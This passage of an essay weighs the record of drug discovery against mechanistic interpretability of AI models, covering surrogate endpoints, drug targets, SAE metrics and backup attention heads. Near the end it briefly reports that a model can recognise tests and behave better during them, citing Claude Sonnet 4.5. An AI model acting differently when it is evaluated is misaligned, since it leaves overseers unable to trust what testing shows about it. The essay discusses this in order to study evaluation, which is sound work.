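HDL, or "good" cholesterol, looked like an equally good surrogate because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles. Drugs that block CETP were expected to raise HDL and lower LDL, and they did. Four companies tested these drugs in large trials.

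| Drug and trial | HDL | LDL | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE (2007) | +72% | −25% | 25% more cardiovascular events and 58% more deaths |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES (2012) | +31 to 40% | Almost no change | No benefit |
| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE (2017) | +133% | −31% | No benefit |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL (2017) | +104% | −18% (all cholesterol except HDL) | 9% fewer major coronary events |

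Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, which the other drugs did not do to any important degree. Its harm was therefore probably due to $u$, so other companies had a reason to continue. But dalcetrapib and evacetrapib had no such obvious fault and still didn't help, which pointed to $b$.

Genetic evidence supported the same conclusion. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant of another gene that raises HDL without affecting LDL. If HDL itself protected the heart, carriers should have had about 13 per cent fewer heart attacks. They had just as many as other people, so HDL is probably more a sign of good health than a cause of it.

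Anacetrapib's benefit was about what one would expect from its effect on the other kinds of cholesterol, so doubling HDL appears to have added nothing. Merck decided not to seek approval for the drug. Evacetrapib's failure is harder to explain, since it lowered LDL by almost a third. One likely reason is that it removed cholesterol from LDL particles without reducing their number as much, and the number seems to matter more.

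Researchers correctly understood what CETP does and how it affects cholesterol readings. They were wrong about the one causal link they had inferred from a correlation.

### Amyloid drugs

Amyloid, a protein fragment that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, had problems as a drug target even though the evidence for it went beyond correlation. Mutations in the genes for its parent protein or for the enzyme that cuts the fragment out cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and a rare Icelandic variant that reduces amyloid production protects against the disease. The same kind of evidence supported PCSK9.

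Results in patients have nevertheless been poor. Verubecestat cut the amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60 per cent without slowing their decline. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab based on a surrogate endpoint, the removal of plaques, after one large trial had shown a small benefit and an identically designed trial had shown none. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

Two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, did slow decline in randomised trials. Decline is usually measured on the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning. The table also includes diranersen, an experimental drug against tau, the other main protein in Alzheimer's disease. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports interim results from a mid-stage trial of the drug.

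| Drug | Acts on | Length of comparison | Less decline than placebo group | Difference on the 18-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | Amyloid | 18 months | 27% | 0.45 |
| Donanemab | Amyloid | 76 weeks | 29% | 0.70 |
| Diranersen, 60 mg | Tau | 96 weeks | 38% | 1.09 |

The benefit looks smaller in points than in percentages. Patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points and those on placebo by 1.66, a difference that many doctors doubt a family would notice. Both antibodies also caused brain swelling, seen on scans in about 13 per cent of patients on lecanemab and 24 per cent on donanemab. Most of these patients had no symptoms, but a few died.

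In November 2026 the makers of lecanemab reported that the gap had grown to 2.05 points after five years. But the randomised comparison ended at 18 months, and the five-year figure compares trial patients with people in a separate observational study (EconoTimes, *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts*, 2026). People who join a drug trial and stay in it for five years may well have declined more slowly even without the drug. *More Evidence That Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer’s Drugs Are a Bust* (Simons, 2026), published the same month, describes a study that casts doubt on whether removing amyloid changes the long-term course of the disease at all. European regulators first rejected another anti-amyloid drug, donanemab, and then cleared it (BioPharma Dive, *Alzheimer's disease*).

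One explanation is timing. Plaques begin to form 15 years or more before symptoms, so amyloid may start the disease while other processes, perhaps involving tau, keep it going. Removing amyloid late would then do little, much as imatinib did little in late leukaemia. Defenders of the amyloid account therefore want to treat people before they have symptoms. Sceptics reply that amyloid may matter less in ordinary old-age Alzheimer's than in the inherited form. The trials so far can't show which side is right, because both expect a small effect in people who are already ill.

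### How much genetic evidence improves the odds

PCSK9 and amyloid both had strong genetic support, and the results were very different, so it is useful to know how such targets do on average. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 drug programmes with databases of genes and diseases. They defined a programme as one target paired with one disease, and gave it genetic support if variation in the target's gene had a known link to that disease or a very similar one. Then they compared success rates from the first human trial to the market:

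$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{X_G / N_G}{X_{0} / N_{0}}.$$

Drug programmes with genetic support succeeded 2.6 times as often as those without it. The ratio was 3.7 when the genetic evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause.

Suppose that 8 per cent of programmes without genetic support succeed. For every 100 programmes of each kind, the ratios imply the following.

| Genetic evidence for the target | Succeed | Fail |
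|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 92 |
| Any kind | 21 | 79 |
| From a Mendelian disease | 30 | 70 |

Most drug programmes fail even with the best genetic evidence for their target. Programmes with genetic support are also rare, at about 7 in every 100 that reach human trials. Those 7 would produce about 1.5 successes and the other 93 about 7.4, so roughly five in six new drugs would still come from targets without genetic support.

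In most of the programmes that Minikel and colleagues examined, the genetic link was found only after the programme had begun, so the ratio does not measure the gain a company gets from choosing its targets by genetics. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls the success of PCSK9 an outlier and says that the benefit of choosing targets this way in advance remains unclear. King, Davis and Degner (2019) provide some evidence on that point in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, where they found that Mendelian links also predicted later successes.

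Most of the genetic links were discovered too late for companies to have given the supported programmes more money or better staff because of them, so the higher success rate probably reflects a real difference between the targets. The benefit was greatest in Phases II and III and smallest in Phase I, which tests safety, as one would expect if genetics helps by identifying true causes.

Far fewer genes lead to a drug than these ratios might suggest. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues counted 19 genes with Mendelian evidence, of which 4 are targets of marketed drugs. Studies of common variants had linked 217 genes to the disease by 2020, but only one of them added a marketed drug target. Of another 645 genes found since then, two are targets of marketed drugs.

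### Cancer drugs that didn't need their targets

Torcetrapib and verubecestat acted on the molecules they were designed to target, but some cancer drugs seem to work without doing so. In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) disabled the gene for MELK, a protein that several types of cancer supposedly needed to grow. The cancer cells grew as fast as before. They also remained sensitive to OTS167, a drug in clinical trials as a MELK inhibitor, so the drug must kill them by some means other than blocking MELK.

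Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, repeated the test with ten drugs aimed at six other proteins. All ten still killed cells that lacked the supposed target. Removing the target is the biological equivalent of ablation in a neural network, and it is a much stricter test than the evidence that had led companies to these proteins.

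Much of that earlier evidence came from RNA interference, a technique that reduces how much of a protein a cell makes. It can also reduce other proteins, so researchers could attribute cell deaths to the wrong gene. The 2019 experiments used CRISPR, which cuts the chosen gene itself.

The team also found out how one of the drugs, OTS964, works. It was supposed to block a protein called PBK, but it potently inhibits another, CDK11, which many cancers need. They discovered this by looking for mutations that made cells resistant to the drug. Resistance mutations had also confirmed imatinib's target.

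A drug can kill cancer cells even when the account of its mechanism is wrong, but companies use that account to decide which patients to treat. The Hospitalist (2019) quotes the team's observation that trials which select patients by a biological marker succeed about twice as often as those that don't. A company that selected patients for high levels of PBK would be using an irrelevant marker. The results are limited because the team worked with laboratory cell lines, and some of the proteins might still matter in rare cancers or in combination with a second target.

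### Eroom's law

Individual failures matter more because drug discovery as a whole became less efficient for most of the past 75 years, even as biology advanced. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues pointed out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over 60 years. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

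Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 while spending rose. Over the same period, reading DNA, testing compounds and working out the shapes of proteins became far cheaper.

It is tempting to blame the industry's move to targets. Williams and Hong (2016), in *Zebrafish small molecule screens*, suggest that poor target selection may be a key reason for the decline. But the fall began in 1950, and companies moved to target-based discovery only in the 1980s. At a constant rate of halving, productivity would already have dropped about tenfold by 1980. Targets can't explain that part, and the original paper proposed four causes, only one of which concerns them:

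1. New drugs have to be better than old ones, which get cheap when their patents expire but work as well as ever. The paper compared this to selling pop songs in a world where everyone can have the Beatles' records for nothing.
2. Regulators have asked for more evidence after each scandal, starting with a law of 1962 that followed the thalidomide disaster.
3. Companies made such good profits for decades that they answered most problems by spending more.
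4. Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a compound's chances in people.

The first cause has become stronger over time. Cheap generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90 per cent. Companies therefore concentrate on diseases that lack effective older drugs, most of which researchers have so far tried and failed to treat.

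Scannell has since put more weight on predictive validity, which is how closely a laboratory test's ranking of compounds matches the ranking they would have in patients. Animal tests for infections and high blood pressure had high validity. These tests led to good drugs, and once the drugs became generics, companies had little further use for the tests. The tests still in use are mostly for diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancer, and their validity has always been low. By Scannell's calculations, raising the correlation between test results and results in patients by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many compounds.

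This account does give targets some of the blame. In Lubroth's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell recalls that early target-based projects first looked for the compound that bound most tightly to a protein and checked everything else later, when it was often too late to fix any problems. In the 1960s and 1970s, James Black, who developed the first beta-blockers, tested compounds on pieces of beating guinea pig heart. Each test was slow, but a single one measured several things that matter in a living body. Scannell thinks aiming at a single target works well for viral infections and single-gene diseases, but much less well in psychiatry and in complex diseases of old age.

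### The trend since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, but spending has risen too, and in the interview Scannell describes drugs per dollar as flat. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which examined more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023, also found that productivity had stabilised without a lasting recovery.

Some researchers credit knowledge of mechanisms for the change. *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery* attributes the gains increasingly to genetics. The strongest support comes from rare diseases in which the body lacks one protein, because researchers know the cause and can treat it directly by replacing the protein. *ENPP1 in Blood and Bone* reports that 88 per cent of such treatments that enter human trials win approval, compared with 15 per cent of other drugs.

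Scannell agrees that genetics has helped with rare diseases, because it lets researchers match a mechanism with the patients who have it and build better laboratory tests. But each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, so a count of approvals exaggerates the improvement. Genetics has probably not much changed which targets companies across the industry choose. In the data from Minikel and colleagues, 4.8 per cent of the programmes now in clinical trials have genetic support, compared with 4.2 per cent of those that companies have abandoned, a difference that could be due to chance.

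Financial returns have recovered more clearly than drugs per dollar, but much of the recovery comes from one class of drugs. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the average expected return on large companies' late-stage research at 10.1 per cent in 2010, 1.2 per cent in 2022 and 7.0 per cent in 2025. Without the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, the 2025 figure would be 2.9 per cent.

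## Whether the drug comparison holds for AI models

Supporters and critics of interpretability both appeal to biology, usually in a sentence or two. The record of drug discovery allows a more careful argument:

1. Mechanistic biology is mature and well funded.
2. Its yield in new drugs is mixed, for reasons that researchers can identify.
3. AI models share those reasons.
4. Mechanistic understanding of AI models should therefore have a mixed yield too.

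This form of the argument is our own, as are the parallels below with drug targets, surrogate endpoints and redundant pathways. Other writers have made looser comparisons with medicine and the life sciences, and they disagree about what those comparisons imply.

### What other writers make of biology

Potts offers biologists, who "seem undaunted by their project", as an example for AI researchers to follow. Their example is a good reason to try to understand AI models mechanistically, but it doesn't show that doing so will help engineers, because biologists were just as undaunted during the decades when drug research was becoming steadily less productive.

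In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by splitting a function into smaller ones, assigning each to a part, and then rebuilding the whole. Their main example is a set of neurons, with about 50,000 weights, that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. After researchers worked out what the neurons do, one of them set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the neurons, but Kästner and Crook use it to show that such explanations are possible and don't describe any repair that came from it.

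In *Neural networks and the human body*, Thomas Dooms compares much of the earlier interpretability research to the theory of the four humours, which led doctors to bleed their patients. He hopes mechanistic interpretability will be the equivalent of modern physiology. But mechanistic research could go wrong in the same way as the old medicine. The humours were themselves a theory of mechanism, and bleeding lasted so long because people found the theory plausible and didn't test the treatment.

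Writing in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott use biology to argue the other side. They argue that nobody could understand an organism by starting from subatomic particles, and that few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. In response to the hope of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for an "MRI for AI", they point out that an MRI scan can show which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

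Drug developers start well above the level of subatomic particles. The leukaemia drug imatinib, for example, came from research on a single protein. So biology supports choosing a suitable level of description, but the level that worked for leukaemia was low compared with the whole patient.

### Is biology mature, and why is its yield mixed?

The first premise is true of molecular biology in general but much less true of the biology of some organs. Kästner and Crook accept that neuroscientists still lack a full account of how the brain works after decades of effort. This is a problem for the argument because some of the worst failures, such as the Alzheimer's drugs, come from the least mature parts of biology. Those failures may show only that incomplete knowledge has little practical benefit. The heart drugs that raised HDL are better evidence, since only one link in the researchers' account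 was wrong.

Interpretability is also much younger than drug research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that people often compare the field to mature sciences although it is still laying its foundations. The field's record so far could therefore understate how useful it will eventually be to engineers.

The second premise holds for two kinds of reasons. Some concern knowledge: a target may not drive the disease, a surrogate endpoint may mislead, or a laboratory test may predict patients' responses poorly. Others concern economics and regulation, such as competition from cheap generic drugs. Prompting plays much the same role for AI models as a generic drug. It is cheap and often works, so a repair based on a mechanism has to beat it.

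*Trained models as scientific specimens* (2026) adds an institutional reason. Translational medicine, which tries to turn laboratory findings into treatments, has several distinct phases, with a "valley of death" between each and the next because experts in one phase can't complete the next alone. An interpretability researcher who finds a faulty component may likewise know little about running a product.

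The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho suspects that the demand for mechanisms is holding drug discovery back. In *Drug Discovery may be in the Cold War Era*, Cho recalls that early translation programs tried to imitate how people understand sentences and never spread beyond narrow uses. Programs that learned statistical patterns from large collections of translated text replaced them. Cho wants drug developers to learn in a similar way from data on patients, treatments and symptoms, without first requiring a detailed understanding of the biology.

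HDL shows the danger of relying on correlations. Its link to heart disease was one of the best-known correlations in medicine, and it led four companies to run expensive trials. Cho plans to address this by using clinical trials and natural experiments to separate causes from coincidences. But translation programs could learn from millions of finished translations, and medicine has no comparable supply of successful new drugs.

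### Four likenesses

The third premise depends on how closely the problems match. The table sets out four parallels.

| AI models | Drug discovery | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| A located component | A drug target | Acting on it may not produce the wanted outcome |
| SAE reconstruction error | A surrogate endpoint | It can look good when the outcome is bad |
| Backup components | Redundant biological pathways | Other parts make up for the blocked one |
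| Behavioural testing | Phenotypic screening | Each can find what works without explaining why |

#### Components and targets

Some of the components researchers have located look like excellent targets. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of its preference for the right verdict. They measured this by replacing the neurons' activations with those from a matching statement with the opposite answer.

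Few drug targets have such a large and direct effect. The experiment shows how to push a verdict towards "true" or "false", but to make verdicts more accurate, a developer would also have to know which way to push on a statement the model gets wrong, and the neurons don't show this.

A treatment can also work for reasons other than the one its inventors gave. The essay *measuring drug target success* says this often happens with drugs, yet anyone who tries to develop a drug without proposing a mechanism loses all credibility. Similarly, edits to facts in language models succeeded in layers where tracing had not located the fact. AI engineers, however, can release a fix that works without proposing a mechanism.

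#### Reconstruction error and surrogates

The parallel with surrogate endpoints is the closest of the four. Researchers want a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the features a model uses, but they can't observe those directly, so they measure how accurately the SAE copies activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that measurement on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic setting, it didn't show which SAEs had found more of the features. Four types of SAE all explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

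Korznikov and colleagues used a real language model to compare normal SAEs with versions in which some parts were random and stayed frozen, or nearly frozen, during training. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how well words could describe their features, while normal ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and normal ones 0.72. So the other usual measurements may be poor surrogates too.

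Researchers have tried to replace reconstruction error with measures closer to what they care about. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests, found that one newer type of SAE separated concepts much better than others despite reconstructing activations slightly less well. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of the tests could give an SAE worse scores the longer it trained. None of the alternatives distinguished between SAEs as steadily as reconstruction error did, so researchers face the same choice as doctors, between a precise surrogate and the outcome that matters.

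#### Backup components

Cells often have more than one pathway to the same result, so a drug can block one and change little. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known equivalent in AI. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Wang and colleagues measured success by the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

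The researchers then ablated all three name movers together, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about other people. The score difference fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads, which had contributed little before, now pushed the model towards the right name. Four of these backup heads closely resembled the name movers. The other four behaved differently, and two of them normally copied both names equally.

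Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled out dropout as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found such compensation in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts.

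Backups make it hard to tell which parts of a model an engineer can safely remove. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to GPT-2 Small and found that removing the name movers changed a score difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single parts in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a useless part. Their method finds backups by measuring each head's importance before and after removing the main heads, so the main heads must already be known.

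However, "backup" may be the wrong word. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the parts that seem to replace the main signal were already counteracting it, and that they have less to counteract when researchers remove it. In the invented example below, the main part contributes 4 points to the right answer.

| Account | State | Main part | Second part | Other parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Intact | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
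| Backup | Main part removed | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Counterweight | Intact | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Counterweight | Main part removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In both cases the total falls by 2, half of what the main part contributed, so complete removal can't show which account is right. Weakening the main part gradually can. A backup that switches on in an emergency should do nothing at first and then respond suddenly, while a counterweight should relax in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal, which they call the dose $\lambda$, and found that the contribution $E_r$ of a typical later part $r$ followed a straight line:

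$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the information about whether the statement is true, and −1 reverses it. A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Of 81 later parts in the four models, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose these parts because the parts' output promoted or suppressed words about truth, and the proportions apply only to them. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, they could test ten heads, and the seven that followed the line were all counterweights.

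If this account is right, the parallel with biology needs changing, because many of these parts compensate more by opposing the main part less when its output falls than by taking over its job. Ablation still makes the main part look less important than it is, so the practical warning holds.

The effect also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed 0.5 points of score supporting the right name from models of different sizes. A model with 410 million parameters made up for the whole loss, but in one with 12 billion, about 0.38 points of it reached the output. When they stored the name-copying heads' weights in 4 bits, 55 per cent of the damage reached the output in the smaller model and 91 per cent in the larger. An engineer who tests compression on a small model may therefore underestimate the harm to a large one, at least on this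 task.

#### Behavioural tests and screens

*Is model interpretability a code smell?*, an essay on AI models for biology, compares using a model without an explanation to phenotypic screening. Finding the protein that a screening hit acts on is difficult and expensive, so companies often carry on without identifying it and adapt their procedures. The essay recommends doing the same with AI, because an explanation after the fact may be just a good story. Vijayaraghavan similarly compares GPT-4 with general anaesthetics, which doctors accept because they have worked in all kinds of surgery.

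Alibaba's gated attention fits the parallel well, because its engineers found the design by trial and explained it afterwards, as a chemist might with a compound found by screening. Most behavioural testing, however, is meant to find faults in a finished model, which makes it more like a clinical trial than a screen. Every repair has to pass these tests, including repairs based on an understanding of the mechanism.

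### Why models should be easier

AI researchers have far better access to their subject than biologists do. McGrath and colleagues point out that AI researchers know a network's causal structure completely, can read every variable at once and can make long chains of interventions quickly. Sharkey and colleagues describe this access as "simply not possible in biological systems". According to the note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, it isn't unusual to record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs, whereas a neuroscientist can record only how some neurons respond to a limited number of stimuli.

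Interventions are also repeatable. The teams that studied GPT-2 Small's name circuit in 2022 and 2026 used identical weights, so they didn't have to consider whether their models differed, as doctors must with patients. The compensation is easier to study too, because a model with fixed weights always reacts the same way to the same ablation on the same prompt, while a cancer can acquire new mutations during treatment.

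Experiments on AI models are quicker than drug trials. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one GPU, and they could create activations whose true features they knew. They needed days of computing to show that a surrogate was unreliable, while the trials that discredited HDL took about a decade. Researchers can also save copies of a model throughout training and watch its mechanisms form, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of the liver. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that a theory of training could explain those mechanisms the way evolution explains living things.

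However, access to a network doesn't settle what its mechanisms mean. McGrath and colleagues add that a network has an enormous number of variables with no obvious meaning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that, for common questions, even a complete record of a network's computation doesn't determine a unique explanation. Researchers had full access to GPT-2 Small but described its counterweights as backups for years, until a better experiment helped correct the description.

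### Why understanding may matter less

Unlike doctors, engineers can change the whole system by training it again. OpenAI repaired its misaligned model this way, without using the "toxic persona" feature it had found. The nearest medical equivalent is probably a transplant, which replaces only one organ or tissue. Doctors need to know about mechanisms partly because they have to treat the body they are given. An engineer with good training data can often fix a model without understanding the mechanism behind the problem.

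AI models are also replaced quickly, whereas a drug aimed at a human protein can stay useful for generations. Anthropic's researchers examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 in 2026, each with different weights. Kästner and Crook reply that findings may transfer between models, because developers increasingly use similar designs and because systems that perform the same hard task efficiently tend to arrive at similar solutions. They add that requiring an explanation of a model, though slow, could be an advantage in high-stakes uses, since the delay would give policymakers time to respond.

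The evidence on whether findings transfer between models is mixed. Ahmad and colleagues found a small core of verdict neurons in all four models, but in different layers, so researchers had to locate them separately in each model. Gupta and colleagues found that even the strength of compensation changed with model size within one family. General patterns such as attention sinks transfer much better, and engineers have used those findings most.

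The third difference is that a model can recognise a test and behave better because of it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes seems to have done. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy. Patients may behave differently in a trial, but those on placebo do too, so comparing the two groups removes much of the effect. When a model can recognise tests, testing is a less reliable final check on every kind of repair. The problem is worst for the behavioural approach, because someone who selects repairs purely by test results has no other evidence.

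### Does the conclusion follow?

The third premise is partly true. In both fields, surrogate measures can mislead, and a strong effect at one location doesn't guarantee a useful intervention. Bodies and AI models also both compensate for interventions, though perhaps by different means. But AI researchers can discover these problems much faster, so they needn't fail as often as drug developers do.

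The conclusion that the yield is "mixed" also predicts little. It could mean that one attempt in three succeeds or one in a hundred, and evidence from drug discovery can't establish the rate for AI. The drug comparison isn't needed to show that results in AI are mixed, because the cases from pruning, editing and auditing already do.

The comparison is more useful for distinguishing how hard a mechanism is to find from how much knowing it helps an engineer, since "yield" covers both. Easy access to weights makes mechanisms easier to find, but knowing them helps less when retraining is cheap. AI researchers could therefore understand their models far better than biologists understand the body and still find fewer uses for what they know. That outcome becomes less likely if models get better at recognising when they are being tested, because engineers would then find it harder to tell whether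 retraining had worked.
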